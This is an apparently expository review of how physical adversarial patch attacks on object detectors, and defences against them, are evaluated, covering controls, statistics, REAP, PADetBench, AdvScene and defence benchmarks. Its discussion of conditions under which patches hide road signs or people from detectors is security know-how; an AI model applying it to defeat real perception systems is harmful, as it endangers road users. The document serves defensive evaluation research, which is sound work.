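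The team recorded 22 videos of a Jeep driving around a property in the Californian desert. They attached patches to its roof and laid others on the ground along its route. They then ran four versions of Faster R-CNN on the footage and found no frame in which a printed patch worked as intended.

A failed attack needs a different control from a successful one. In the example frames, the detector drew a box around the Jeep despite the patch on its roof, so a neutral patch would have added little. However, a printing mistake could make a detector look robust, so the tester has to show that the same printed patch works under some conditions.

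The patches worked when the team pasted them digitally into the desert frames. Close-up phone photographs of the printed patches also produced many false detections on the paper, whereas a photograph of a white wall produced none. This showed that printing had not destroyed the pattern. But when the team photographed the whole Jeep with several patches on it, the false detections on the patches disappeared. The team suspected that the change in scale or lighting was the cause.

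Another digital test supports scale as the cause. In the paper's example, shrinking the patch to 89.5% of its size, with the rest of the image unchanged, removed its effect completely. The patch would look that much smaller to a drone that climbed from 400 to 447 ft. One patch that the team had trained at random scales between half and double size did no better.

The digital scores may have raised expectations too high before the flight. On the strongest of the four detectors, the smaller patch lowered mAP from 0.71 to 0.14, while a random patch left it at 0.71. But average recall fell only from 0.77 to 0.74. The patch mostly added false boxes, and the detector still found nearly as many vehicles as before.

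### An average over unpaired frames

The June 2026 study filmed cars from about 40 m, roughly the height of a ten-storey building, and from a drone at about 60 m. The researchers put a sheet of 1.19 × 0.84 m on the roof of a car, or laid long strips on the ground around it. They couldn't film matching frames with and without a patch, so they compared averages:

OSR = (mean objectness score in frames with the patch) / (mean objectness score in frames without it)

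OSR stands for objectness score ratio, and a lower value means a stronger attack. Roof patches had ratios of 0.20 to 0.34 from 40 m, and of 0.21, 0.51 and 0.75 from 60 m. The strips on the ground had ratios of 0.43 and 0.75 from 40 m. (The caption of the results table cites the earlier *Physical Adversarial Attacks on an Aerial Imagery Object Detector*, so these measurements may not be new.)

The ratio can be badly wrong if the two sets of frames differ in altitude. Suppose a car without a patch averages a score of 0.9 from 40 m and 0.5 from 60 m, and the researchers pool footage from both heights.

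| | Clean frames taken from 40 m | Patched frames taken from 40 m | Mean, clean | Mean, patched | OSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch with no effect | 80% | 20% | 0.82 | 0.58 | 0.71 |
| Patch that halves every score | 20% | 80% | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.71 |

A useless patch and a strong one get the same ratio. The study reports its two sites separately, which removes the largest difference in altitude, but smaller differences can remain within each site. A drone that drifts from 60 m to 66 m makes the car 9% smaller in the image. Calculating a separate ratio for each narrow range of altitude, or of pixels on target, would largely solve this problem.

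The outdoor test also had no random patch. In the digital tests without simulated weather, a random patch on the roof lowered mAP from 56.2% to 20.0%, and the optimised one lowered it to 6.0%. Random noise therefore accounts for 36 of the 50 points lost. Its share is smaller when measured by objectness scores, which noise reduced by 29% on average and the optimised patch by 73%. If a printed sheet of noise also reduced scores by 29% outdoors, its ratio would be about 0.71, a slightly stronger effect than that of the weakest roof patch, whose ratio was 0.75.

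### Runs that cannot be repeated

A tester can't make two outdoor runs identical, but can prevent most of the differences from favouring one patch.

The simplest way to track distance is to mark the ground at measured intervals. The tester notes the frame in which the person or car passes each mark and interpolates the distance for the frames in between. Accuracy matters most at short range, because an error of half a metre changes the target's height in the image by about 10% at 5 m but by less than 2% at 30 m. If the camera is mounted in a moving car, the tester should measure from the camera rather than the bumper, which may be 2 m in front of it.

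The order of the runs matters because outdoor conditions can change between runs. Suppose the light is fading, so that the detection rate falls from 90% in the first run to 86%, 82% and 78% in the next three, whichever patch the person wears. If the tester films two neutral runs and then two adversarial ones, the averages are 88% and 80%, and the adversarial pattern falsely appears to lower detection by 8 percentage points. If the order is neutral, adversarial, adversarial, neutral, both averages are 84%.

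That order cancels a steady drift but not a sudden cloud. Each adversarial run should therefore have a neutral run immediately before or after it, with a coin toss to decide which comes first. A third run without any patch gives the clean detection rate and the covering effect. If the sun comes out halfway through a set of three runs, the tester can discard the set and film it again. (Patch defences are easier to compare, because the tester can run the same footage with and without the defence.)

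Even consecutive runs differ in speed and path, so it is better to compare frames by pixels on target than by time. The tester groups frames into narrow bands of target height, say 50 to 55 pixels, and compares detection rates within each band. The heights must come from ground marks or hand-drawn boxes. If they came from the detector's own boxes, frames where it missed the target would have no height and would drop out of the comparison. Matching by pixels equalises only size, so the light and camera angle must still be similar.

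### What 600 frames are worth

A camera at 30 frames per second in a car moving at 7 km/h records a frame every 6.5 cm. At a distance of 10 m, the height of a 170-pixel person changes by about one pixel between frames. The pose, light and background hardly change either, so the detector usually gives the same result on neighbouring frames, as with the near-identical frames in each vase recording.

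The within-walk correlation, ρ, measures how similar the results from one walk are. It is 0 if frames from the same walk are no more alike than frames from different walks, and 1 if every frame in a walk has the same result. With m frames per walk, the variance of the average detection rate is larger than it would be for independent frames by a factor called the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

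The formula follows from the variance of the sum of m results, which consists of m variances and m(m − 1) covariances, each covariance being ρ times as large as a variance. If the frames were independent, only the m variances would remain.

If a test records 10 walks of 60 frames each, and frames from the same walk have a correlation of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 59 × 0.5 = 30.5. The 600 frames then carry as much information as 600/30.5, or about 20, independent frames. For a detection rate of 50%, the 95% margin of error is ±22 percentage points, compared with ±4 for 600 independent frames.

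Filming at a higher frame rate hardly helps, because ten times as many frames from the same 10 walks would still be equivalent to only about 20 independent frames. Spreading 600 frames over 20 walks would raise that to about 39.

Huang and colleagues' main physical result is an attack success rate (ASR) of 74.8%, based on 392 misses in 525 images. The margin of error would be about ±4 percentage points if the images were independent, but ±19 if they came from 10 recordings with a correlation of 0.5 between images from the same recording. Huang and colleagues don't state how many recordings the images came from.

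The formula treats all frames in a walk as equally similar, although neighbouring frames are more alike than distant ones. It is also best applied separately to each distance band, because frames at 5 m and 30 m differ for reasons other than chance.

### Testing the difference between two patches

Resampling whole walks gives a margin of error without an estimate of how correlated the frames are. From 10 pairs of neutral and adversarial walks, a computer draws 10 pairs at random, allowing repeats, and calculates the pattern effect from all their frames. It repeats this several thousand times, and the middle 95% of the results form the confidence interval. Resampling individual frames would make the interval far too narrow because it would treat nearly identical frames as independent evidence.

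With only a few walks, even this interval is unreliable. A safer check is to calculate how often chance alone would produce a difference at least as large as the one observed. If the pattern has no effect, swapping the labels "neutral" and "adversarial" within any pair makes no difference on average. Five pairs allow 2⁵ = 32 combinations of swaps. Even if the adversarial patch did better in every pair, the original labels and their complete reversal would give equally large differences in opposite directions, so the p-value couldn't fall below 2/32, or about 6%. Six pairs lower the minimum to about 3%, so a test at the customary 5% limit needs at least six pairs.

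McNemar's test suits paired yes-or-no results. For example, a tester could use it after filming 40 pairs of walks and taking one frame from each at the 20 m mark.

| | Detected with adversarial patch | Missed with adversarial patch |
|---|---|---|
| Detected with neutral patch | 20 | 12 |
| Missed with neutral patch | 3 | 5 |

The detector found the person in 32 frames with the neutral patch and in 23 with the adversarial one, a pattern effect of 22.5 percentage points. The test uses only the 15 pairs in which the two frames had different results, because the other 25 don't help to decide between the patches. If the pattern had no effect, those 15 should split about evenly. They split 12 to 3, and a split at least that uneven, in either direction, would occur by chance about 3.5% of the time.

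The conditional attack success rate (cASR) for these pairs is 12/32, or 37.5%. It leaves out the three pairs in which the detector found the object only with the adversarial patch. McNemar's test includes those pairs, so it is useful to report alongside cASR.

The test assumes the pairs are independent. If the tester took ten neighbouring frames from each walk instead of one, the split might become 120 to 30. The evidence would then look overwhelming, even though the tester had filmed no additional walks.

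When distance and occlusion both vary, a regression can use all the runs together. For a result that is either "detected" or "missed", the usual choice is logistic regression, which models the logarithm of the odds of detection:

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + b × patch + c × pattern + d × log(h/50) + e × occlusion + g × pattern × log(h/50)

Here p is the probability of detection and h is the target's height in pixels. "Patch" is 1 when the person wears any patch, neutral or adversarial, and "pattern" is 1 only for the adversarial one. The coefficient b measures the covering effect, and c measures the pattern effect on a target 50 pixels high. The last term shows whether the pattern effect changes with size. "Occlusion" is the share of the target that other objects hide. The model also needs a separate offset for each walk, because frames from the same walk are not independent.

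The coefficients are changes in log-odds, which are easy to misread as percentage points. Suppose the pattern lowers the log-odds by 2.2 at every distance. Where the detector finds 90% of people with a neutral patch, the pattern reduces the rate to 50%, a loss of 40 points. Where the detector finds only 10%, the pattern reduces the rate to about 1%, a loss of 9 points. A report should therefore convert the results into detection rates at several distances.

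A regression can't separate the effects of conditions that always changed together in the recordings. For example, it can't tell occlusion from distance if everyone behind a parked car was also far away. In Huang and colleagues' outdoor walks, distance and camera angle changed together because the camera stayed 5 m above the ground. Their camera stand was adjustable, so they could also have recorded from 3 m. At that height, the camera would look down at the feet of a person 9 m away at 18°, the same angle as from 5 m up with the person 15 m away. Recording both would have changed the person's size in the image while keeping that angle fixed.

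## Repeating the same view in photographs, simulators and reconstructed scenes

Outdoors, a tester cannot film exactly the same walk twice with only the patch changed. On a computer, the tester can run the detector on the same view with no patch, a neutral patch and an adversarial patch. The laboratory test with a screen on cardboard cut-outs did nearly the same. For street scenes, researchers have added patches to real photographs, built scenes in a driving simulator, and reconstructed real places so that they can move the camera afterwards. These methods remove accidental differences between runs, but they add a source of error, because a patch added by computer may affect a detector more or less than a printed one would.

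### Patches drawn onto real road signs

*REAP* (Hingun, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2022) provides 14,651 road signs in 8,433 street photographs from around the world, prepared so that anyone can draw a patch onto them. For each sign, software traces the outline, fits an ellipse or polygon to it and picks out four reference points, or three if the sign is a triangle. Matching these to the same points on a flat drawing of the sign gives the perspective, so if a sign is turned away from the camera, the patch is narrowed to match. The researchers inspected every sign and corrected the errors by hand.

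They also adjusted each patch to the light on the sign:

relit patch = α × patch + β

Here β is the 20th percentile of the sign's pixel values, and α is the 80th percentile minus the 20th. If the 20th percentile is 0.2 and the 80th is 0.6, on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), then β is 0.2 and α is 0.4. Black parts of the patch become 0.2 and white parts become 0.6, which gives the patch about the same brightness range as the sign.

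To check the realism, the team photographed 11 real signs in four settings, with and without a printed patch, and drew the same patch into the photographs that lacked it. The drawn patch differed from the printed one by about 0.11 in pixel value. This check compares only how the patches look, so it doesn't show whether a detector responds to both in the same way.

Leaving out the lighting step raised the attack success rate (ASR) by 14 percentage points for Faster R-CNN and by 23 for YOLOF, a single-stage detector. Simplifying the perspective had a smaller effect. In a cruder test that placed artificial signs on random backgrounds, a 10-inch (25 cm) square patch reached an ASR of 73% on Faster R-CNN, compared with 39% on the real signs.

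REAP does not test a neutral patch, which makes its results for large patches hard to interpret. In the largest attack, which used two 10 × 20 inch patches, Faster R-CNN missed or misclassified 50.0% of the signs, up from 4.3% with no patch. But the patches cover about 37% of a stop sign 36 inches wide, and covering that much with plain grey might also cause many failures. Hingun and colleagues count only signs that the detector recognises without a patch, which excludes signs it would miss anyway but does not control for the effect of covering part of the sign. A full run of the benchmark takes about five hours on their computer, so adding a grey patch would not take long.

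### Why small signs seem easier to attack

REAP sets patch size in inches, so the same patch covers a larger share of a small sign than of a large one. The table shows the ASR in per cent for the 10-inch patch on signs of the same shape but different sizes. DINO is a transformer-based detector. The share of each sign covered by the patch is calculated from the published dimensions, which are assumed to be side lengths for diamonds.

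| Sign | Size | Share covered | Faster R-CNN | YOLOF | DINO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small diamond | 0.60 × 0.60 m | 18% | 89.1 | 89.0 | 61.0 |
| Large diamond | 0.92 × 0.92 m | 8% | 6.1 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| Small rectangle | 0.46 × 0.61 m | 23% | 62.0 | 80.1 | 49.5 |
| Medium rectangle | 0.76 × 0.92 m | 9% | 34.0 | 29.5 | 41.4 |
| Large rectangle | 0.92 × 1.22 m | 6% | 10.2 | 11.7 | 2.9 |

The attack succeeds far more often on the small signs, but the patch covers two to four times as large a share of their area, so some of the difference could come from hiding more of the sign. The share covered isn't the only influence. The patch covers about 9% of a stop sign and 10% of a give-way sign, but its attack success rate on Faster R-CNN was 27.7% on stop signs and 3.8% on give-way signs.

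The labels may also inflate some of these figures. In this version of the benchmark, "small diamond" and "large diamond" are separate classes, and a wrong class counts as a successful attack even if the detector finds the sign and only gets its size wrong. One of the extra tests suggests that this happens. The researchers covered whole signs with a 50-inch patch and ran a version of DINO that they had trained on patched images. The ASR was 2% for small diamonds and 94.5% for large ones, as one would expect if the detector recognised the diamond shape and nearly always labelled it "small".

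The sign sizes are assumptions, because a photograph doesn't show how big a sign is. Hingun and colleagues assigned every sign in a class the standard American size for expressways. But a stop sign can be 24, 36 or 48 inches wide. If a sign treated as 36 inches wide is actually 24, its "10-inch" patch corresponds to a printed patch of 6.7 inches.

Under this assumption, the patch covers the same share of every sign in a class, near or far. Sorting the stop signs by their height in pixels would therefore show how the attack's effect changes with size in the image while the share covered stays constant. The published results by sign class can't show this.

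The average also gives all eleven classes equal weight, although circles alone make up 54% of the signs. Weighting the Faster R-CNN results by the number of signs in each class lowers the average ASR from 39% to about 32%.

### The same street in a simulator

A photograph fixes the distance, angle and weather, but a simulator lets the tester change each one separately. Some of the stop-sign studies used simulators to find out whether a car would brake. *PADetBench* (Lian, Pan and colleagues, 2024) instead used CARLA to compare the outputs of 48 detectors under 23 attacks. Its main experiment used 7,200 rendered images for each attack, showing three objects at three places on the map, in ten kinds of weather, from five distances, eight directions and two vertical angles.

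They rendered the same views with clean objects and with objects covered in random noise. This gives the three detection rates needed to separate the covering effect from the pattern effect. However, their success rate uses only two of them:

ASR = 1 − (recall under attack) / (recall on clean objects)

Suppose a detector finds 80% of the clean cars, 70% of those covered in noise and 56% of those with an adversarial pattern. The formula gives an ASR of 1 − 56/80 = 30%. Using the noise-covered cars as the baseline instead gives 1 − 56/70 = 20%, so a third of the apparent success would come from the unusual paint.

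The noise may also be too mild to be a good control. Lian and colleagues limited how far the noise could change any colour value, while an adversarial camouflage replaces the car's entire paint job. If the limit is tight, a noisy car looks only slightly grainier than the clean one. A random pattern with the same contrast and colours as the adversarial one would be a fairer comparison.

The attacks lowered average recall by up to 50% for vehicles, but by less than 20% for people. The researchers suggest that vehicle attacks work better because they are designed for a three-dimensional object, whereas most attacks on people are flat patches that work only from certain views.

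The scoring could also make the attacks look weaker than they are. The paper describes the 50 in its main measure, mAR50, as a confidence threshold of 0.5, but it usually means a required IoU of 0.5. If the software follows the usual meaning, a person whose confidence score fell from 0.9 to 0.2 might still count as detected.

The main results combine 1,440 images from each of the five distances, so every distance has equal weight, unlike in frames from an approaching car. Lian and colleagues also varied distance, weather and viewing angle separately, and concluded that such conditions easily change how well an attack works. These tests used sets of only 100 images. Even if all 100 came from one distance and were independent, a detection rate of 50% would have a margin of error of about ±10 percentage points, which is too large to show small differences between neighbouring distances.

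The 7,200 images show only three objects in three places, so they also cannot be treated as independent trials. Rendering the same scenes in more weather conditions would not show whether an attack fails on a different car or street.

### Rebuilding a real place from photographs

A simulated street need not resemble the place where someone would put up a patch. Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *AdvScene*, instead start from a real object in its real surroundings. Their method has four steps:

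1. Photograph the object without a patch from many positions, and reconstruct the scene in three dimensions.
2. Choose one of the views, called the anchor view, and make a patch for it with an existing attack method.
3. Add that patch to the reconstructed scene.
4. Render the scene from new camera positions, with and without the patch, and run the model on the images.

The reconstruction uses 3D Gaussian splatting, which represents the scene as a very large number of soft-edged blobs, each with a position, shape, colour and opacity. Software draws a new view by projecting the blobs onto the image and blending them.

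Adding the patch is the difficult step, because the anchor view shows what the patch looks like but not how far away it is. A patch on a sign and a smaller one floating halfway to the camera would look identical in the anchor view, but the floating patch would appear in the wrong place from anywhere else. Photographing the real patch from many positions would show where it is, but would require a new physical experiment for every patch.

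Yuan and Zhang therefore keep the patch on the object's surface. They recolour the existing surface blobs without moving them. These blobs are too coarse to reproduce a fine pattern, so the software adds new ones on a plane fitted to the front of the object and allows them to move only slightly from it. It then adjusts the colours until the patch matches the anchor image, penalising any change outside the patch in the anchor view and other views.

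Matching the anchor view well doesn't guarantee a good result in other views. When the researchers switched off the step that holds the new blobs to the surface, the average error inside the patch in the anchor view fell from 0.127 to 0.115. But the patch fitted the object less well, and the depth error in other views rose from 0.124 to 0.135.

The reconstructed scene also differs from the original photographs. In the anchor view, the average pixel error between the clean rendering and the photograph was 0.137. Outside the patch, the clean and patched renderings differed by only 0.049. A tester should therefore compare a patched rendering with a clean one. Comparing it with a photograph would mix the effects of the patch and the reconstruction.

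### The operational envelope

Yuan and Zhang call the set of viewing conditions under which a fixed patch succeeds its operational envelope. In symbols,

E = {θ : S(θ) = 1}

where θ is a full description of the view and S(θ) is 1 if the attack succeeds in that view and 0 if it doesn't. The description has nine numbers. Three give the direction in which the camera points, three give its position relative to the object (including distance), and three describe the zoom and the image's horizontal and vertical shift.

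An envelope is more informative than an average success rate, because two patches can have the same average even if one works from 5 to 15 m and the other from 30 to 40 m.

For an attack that makes objects disappear, this definition includes views where the patch makes no difference. When the object is far enough from the camera, the detector misses it whatever is attached to it, so S(θ) is 1 and the view belongs to the envelope. Even a blank sheet of paper therefore has an envelope, which includes every distance beyond the detector's range.

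Yuan and Zhang deal with this by also reporting the attack gain, which is the failure rate with the patch minus the failure rate without it. That removes ordinary misses, but the gain is still the sum of the effect of covering the object and the effect of the patch's pattern. To separate them, a tester could put a grey square in the anchor image, add it to the scene in the same way and render the same views. The envelope could then include only views in which the detector finds the object with the grey square but not with the adversarial patch.

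The experiments also measure only part of the envelope, because the researchers changed one of the nine numbers at a time. They used 91 values for each number and three slightly different versions of each value, which makes 9 × 91 × 3 = 2,457 views per scene. These views show how far the camera can move back or sideways, but not what happens when distance and angle change together, as they do when a car passes a roadside sign. A patch might work at twice the anchor distance when seen from the original direction, and at a 40° angle from the original distance, but fail at 1.5 times the distance and a 30° angle.

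### Real photographs from seven scenes

The check on AdvScene compares how a model responds, which REAP's realism test does not. Yuan and Zhang printed patches for seven objects: three road signs, a laptop, a binder, a book and an envelope. They took about 305 photographs per scene, estimated the camera position for each and rendered the reconstructed scene from the same position. For comparison, they warped the flat patch to fit each view and pasted it onto the clean rendering. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) in per cent.

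| Distance | Angle | Real photographs | Pasted patch | AdvScene |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under 1 m | Under 15° | 62.6 | 50.0 | 58.6 |
| Under 1 m | 15–45° | 30.2 | 57.7 | 31.7 |
| Under 1 m | 45° or more | 0.2 | 59.9 | 0.0 |
| 1–3 m | Under 15° | 60.7 | 44.5 | 63.7 |
| 1–3 m | 15–45° | 49.0 | 47.2 | 53.4 |
| 1–3 m | 45° or more | 66.9 | 55.6 | 61.6 |
| 3 m or more | Under 15° | 24.7 | 13.9 | 42.2 |
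| 3 m or more | 15–45° | 20.2 | 8.3 | 34.8 |
| All | All | 45.3 | 51.7 | 46.0 |

The error is largest in close side views, where the printed patch almost never worked but the pasted one succeeded 60% of the time. A real patch looks half as wide at an angle of 60° as it does from the front. Yuan and Zhang explain that the pasted patch kept too much of its front-facing appearance. REAP's patches should have this problem less, because their perspective is based on the sign's corners.

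The paper's main figures are 99.30% agreement for AdvScene and 93.54% for the pasted patch, where agreement means 100% minus the difference between the two overall success rates. This measure is very lenient, because an overestimate in one group of views can cancel an underestimate in another. A program that labelled views "success" at random 45% of the time, without using the images, would also score over 99%.

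Averaging the agreement over the eight groups of views prevents these errors from cancelling. AdvScene then scores 93.7% and the pasted patch 81.0%. AdvScene's agreement is lower than its headline figure, but its lead over pasting is larger. Each rendering matches one photograph, so the researchers could also have reported how often the attack had the same result in both images.

Beyond 3 m, AdvScene overestimated the success rate by about 70%, and the pasted patch was closer to the real result in both groups. Yuan and Zhang attribute the error to the small number of pixels on the target, which increases the effect of mistakes in the reconstruction or the camera position. They treat only near and medium distances as reliable, which leaves out the longer distances that matter for driving.

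The check also used an image classifier, and the attack succeeded only if the classifier gave one particular wrong label. A blurred reconstruction would rarely produce that label by accident, but it could easily make a detector miss an object. Good agreement in this test therefore doesn't establish that AdvScene predicts missed detections equally well.

### Road signs in the Waymo scenes

Yuan and Zhang then used 28 scenes with road signs from the Waymo Open Dataset to test whether patches could hide the signs from the detectors YOLOv8 and RT-DETR. The attack gain was highest in favourable views near the anchor and fell as the distance or viewing angle changed. It fell faster than it did in 59 other scenes filmed around a single object, such as a suitcase or a bench. The two detectors responded differently to the same changes of view.

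The paper gives distance as a multiple of the anchor distance. If the anchor distance from camera to sign is 10 m in one scene and 25 m in another, a multiple of 2 means 20 m in the first and 50 m in the second. A curve averaged over such scenes can't show whether the patches work in the system-critical range. Reporting the height of each sign in pixels would make the scenes comparable.

As in the vase experiment, a smaller effect doesn't necessarily mean that the pattern has become less effective, because the gain can't exceed the clean detection rate. That rate therefore has to appear next to the gain at every distance. A roadside sign is nearly always more than 3 m from the car, so these tests are mostly outside the distances at which AdvScene agreed well with real photographs.

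Moving the camera left of the anchor view gave different results from moving it right, and averaging the two would hide this difference. A car's camera views roadside signs from one side, so moving it one way angles the sign further away from the camera, while moving it the other way brings the sign closer to face-on.

Changing the zoom separates the effect of an object's size in the image from the effect of its distance, because zooming out makes the object smaller without moving the camera, so the perspective stays the same. In the single-object scenes, zooming out lowered the success rate of attacks on classifiers, and zooming in raised it until it levelled off or the surroundings no longer fitted in the frame. This suggests that a patch is less effective at a distance at least partly because it covers fewer pixels.

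These envelopes apply to patches made for one particular scene. When the researchers moved a patch to another scene with the same kind of object, such as a different book, its success rate against classifiers dropped almost to the level with no patch. The task is harder in REAP because each patch has to work on every sign of its class.

### Crossing occlusion with distance

None of AdvScene's nine numbers represents an obstacle in front of the target. The 2021 evaluation of FCA, a whole-car camouflage also included in PADetBench, filled this gap by tabulating results for each combination of occlusion and distance. In a simulator, a tester can place the same obstacle in front of the car at each distance and change only the paint. The table below uses invented detection rates to show what this design can reveal.

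| Distance | Share of car hidden | Plain paint | Random paint | Camouflage | Covering effect | Pattern effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 0% | 99% | 96% | 40% | 3 points | 56 points |
| 10 m | 50% | 90% | 80% | 45% | 10 points | 35 points |
| 30 m | 0% | 92% | 84% | 50% | 8 points | 34 points |
| 30 m | 50% | 50% | 32% | 25% | 18 points | 7 points |

With plain paint, detection falls by 9 points when the obstacle is added at 10 m, and by 7 when an unobstructed car is moved back to 30 m. It falls by 49 when both changes are made, so testing occlusion and distance separately would miss their combined effect.

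The bottom row also shows why the random paint is necessary. The camouflage has its highest attack success rate there (75%), although its pattern has almost no effect. A tester who compared it only with plain paint would attribute 25 points to the camouflage, but 18 of those points come from painting the car in any unusual way.

### Changing the lamp or changing the pixels

Testers often imitate dusk or coloured street lighting by altering an image's brightness and colours. *Breaking the Illusion* compared such edits with real lighting changes in a room in Graz, using a scene of seven objects, including a cup, a bottle and a tennis racket. The main patch lay beside the objects, hid none of them, and disrupted YOLOv3's detections across the scene.

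For size and rotation, the real and digital tests gave similar trends, although the digital patch was generally stronger. The results differed for brightness. The researchers varied the light from 4 to 61 lux and fixed the camera's exposure time so that the camera couldn't compensate. Once parts of the image became too bright for the camera to record, the printed patch stopped working and detection returned to its level without a patch, while the digital patch worked about equally well over the whole range.

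Overexposure (clipping) removes the differences between light shades. Suppose two parts of a patch have pixel values of 0.5 and 0.8, and the light doubles. The values would become 1.0 and 1.6, but the camera can't record anything above 1.0, so both parts turn white and that part of the pattern disappears. Automatic exposure could prevent this, so the same patch may fail on one camera and work on another in the same light.

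Coloured light produced the largest reported gap. The detector's mAP with the printed patch was 0.40 under a coloured lamp but 0.14 with a digital imitation of the same light, so the digital test made the attack look much stronger. The paper reports this difference of 26 percentage points as a discrepancy of about 64%, relative to 0.40.

That figure comes from one example and is less precise than it looks, because in a scene with seven objects, finding or missing one changes mAP by roughly 0.14. The gap may amount to about two objects. The imitation was also imperfect. The researchers used a small neural network to choose the digital colour settings and had only 28 images to train and test it. A better match might have narrowed the gap.

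The wider comparison is more convincing. Without a patch, YOLOv3 detected the objects about equally well under every colour of lamp. But the printed patch failed under a broad range of blue to magenta light, while the digital version showed only slight disturbances, and at different hues. The light therefore changed the patch's effect without making the objects harder to detect.

REAP's lighting formula can't reproduce overexposure or coloured light. It multiplies and shifts all pixel values by the same amounts, so two different shades in the patch remain different even on an overexposed sign. It also applies the same change to red, green and blue, so a patch under an orange street lamp becomes darker but not more orange. To test a patch in glare or coloured light, the researcher has to print it and a neutral patch on the same paper, then photograph both under the actual lighting.

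## Comparing patch defences at different distances

Researchers usually score a patch defence by how well the detector performs on patched images with the defence on. That score also depends on how strong the attack was at the tested distance and how much of the target the patch covers, so it can't be used to rank defences tested at different distances.

### Eleven defences on the same images

In *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, Zheng, Sun and colleagues (2025) found that earlier studies had tested defences with different attacks, settings and patch positions. They retested 11 defences under the same conditions. They used 13 attack methods and 11 detectors to make 94 patches, then pasted these into photographs from INRIA Person and COCO to produce 94,000 images of 416 × 416 pixels. They measured AP at an IoU of 0.5, attack success rate (ASR), processing time, and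 how accurately each defence located the patch.

The table shows AP for people, in per cent, averaged over the detectors. It leaves out two "certified" defences, which come with a mathematical guarantee for patches of limited size and number, because the researchers tested them separately. The last column comes from the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*.

| Defence | What it treats as a patch | AP, patched | AP, no patch |
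|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 30.7 | 92.7 |
| NutNet | areas that a network trained on clean images rebuilds badly | 76.5 | 89.4 |
| PAD | areas that differ from their surroundings | 76.1 | 91.4 |
| NAPGuard | whatever a detector trained on patches finds | 75.9 | 92.7 |
| LGS | areas with abrupt changes between pixels | 71.6 | 86.6 |
| Ad-YOLO | an extra "patch" class in the detector | 63.1 | 92.7 |
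| SAC | whatever a segmentation network trained on patches outlines | 60.9 | 92.7 |
| Jedi | areas with high entropy (irregular detail) | 58.9 | 87.9 |
| Zmask | areas that cause unusually strong signals inside the network | 56.7 | 91.0 |
| DIFFender | areas picked out by an image-generating model | 56.2 | 86.6 |

The first three defences scored nearly the same on patched images, but PAD took about 30 seconds per image, which is far too slow for use in a car.

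Even with NutNet, AP was 16 points lower than on clean images without a defence. Some of that gap may arise because the patch covers part of the object, but Zheng and colleagues report no results with a neutral patch, so how much is unknown.

### Finding the patch and finding the person

Some earlier studies scored defences only by how accurately they located the patch. Zheng and colleagues measured this as the IoU between the area a defence masked and the true area of the patch. NAPGuard located patches best by a wide margin, but NutNet had the lowest attack success rate (ASR) despite being only average at locating them.

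Their results for AdvPatch, the attack by Thys and colleagues, show little relation between mask IoU and AP. SAC, PAD and NutNet all had a mask IoU of about 21%, but AP was 52% with SAC, 68% with PAD and 72% with NutNet.

Two masks with the same IoU can hide different amounts of a patch. A mask that covers exactly half of the patch and nothing else has an IoU of 0.5 and leaves half of the pattern visible. A mask that covers the whole patch and an equal area of background also has an IoU of 0.5, but it hides the entire pattern.

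Mask accuracy can also hide failures at long range. Zheng and colleagues calculated it both as a single IoU over the pixels of all images and as the average of each image's IoU. Suppose a defence masks a patch of 1,600 pixels perfectly at 10 m and misses the same patch at 40 m, where it covers 100 pixels. The single IoU is 1,600/1,700, or 94%, while the average of the two images' IoUs (100% and 0%) is 50%.

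The defences found larger patches more easily, but AP after defence was lower with larger patches. The lower AP is consistent with larger patches hiding more of the person, but a larger pattern is also a stronger attack.

### Printed patches at 3, 6 and 9 metres

For their physical test, Zheng and colleagues printed 30 patches and took 540 frames with an iPhone 16 Pro. They varied the distance (3, 6 or 9 m), the light (five levels) and the viewing angle (up to 90° to either side).

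With no defence, AP rose from 60% at the shortest distance to 85% at the longest. (The paper gives the range as 0 to 9 m, although its shortest listed distance is 3 m.) A new defence tested only at 9 m could therefore have a higher AP than a much better one tested at 3 m.

The rise probably means that the patterns lost strength while the people were still large enough to detect, so it would not continue indefinitely.

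Bright light and oblique views can also make a defence look better than it is. Attacks weakened and the defended detectors did better as the light got brighter. The defences did worst within 30° of a frontal view, where AP was 30–50% lower than at other angles.

The design doesn't fully separate the effects of distance, light and angle. Each patch had 18 frames on average, and three distances and five light levels already make 15 combinations before the angle changes. The frames can't have covered every combination for every patch, so those averaged at each distance may also differ in light or angle. The paper's description of the test also gives no clean detection rate for each distance.

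Zheng and colleagues conclude that defences that work digitally generally work on printed patches too. The exception was PAD, which came second in the digital tests but did worse than many other defences in the physical one. It found and removed the patches, but it often mistook people for patches and masked them as well. In *PAD*, Jing and colleagues (2024) had reported notable improvements over other defences in their own physical experiments. A person who stands out from a plain background may fit PAD's description of a patch, which would explain why the problem appears only in some scenes.

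Defences also respond to distance in different ways. In *A Single Set of Adversarial Clothes Breaks Multiple Defense Methods*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) filmed two people in a shirt and trousers covered with an adversarial pattern, and ran nine defences on the footage. Without a defence, the attack success rate averaged 99% over all distances when the wearer faced directly towards or away from the camera, so distance hardly weakened the attack. LGS and UDF (a trained border placed around the image) did much better when the person was more than 6 m away. Jedi and IDBD, which both look for high entropy, did better at short range, so a ranking of defences measured at 4 m may be wrong at 8 m.

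More data is needed to confirm these differences. The published rates at 4 m are all multiples of 1/128, which suggests that each was calculated from 128 frames, and those frames came from videos of only two people.

### What each kind of defence can recover

If a defence finds a patch exactly and paints it grey, the detector receives the same image as it would with a neutral grey patch. Perfect masking therefore removes the entire pattern effect but none of the covering effect. In the vase experiment at 20 inches, for example, a perfect white mask could have raised the detection rate only from 0% to 6%.

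The shade of the mask matters a little. NutNet uses mid-grey, and all 28 detectors tested by Bayer and colleagues seemed sensitive to that shade. In the supplement to *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors*, black masks worked better than grey ones, but the difference was small compared with the differences between defences.

Smoothing has much the same limit as masking, because a blurred patch still hides what is behind it. LGS originally smoothed the suspicious areas, but Zheng and colleagues masked them instead, to treat all the defences alike. Their LGS results therefore measure how well it finds patches, not how well smoothing works.

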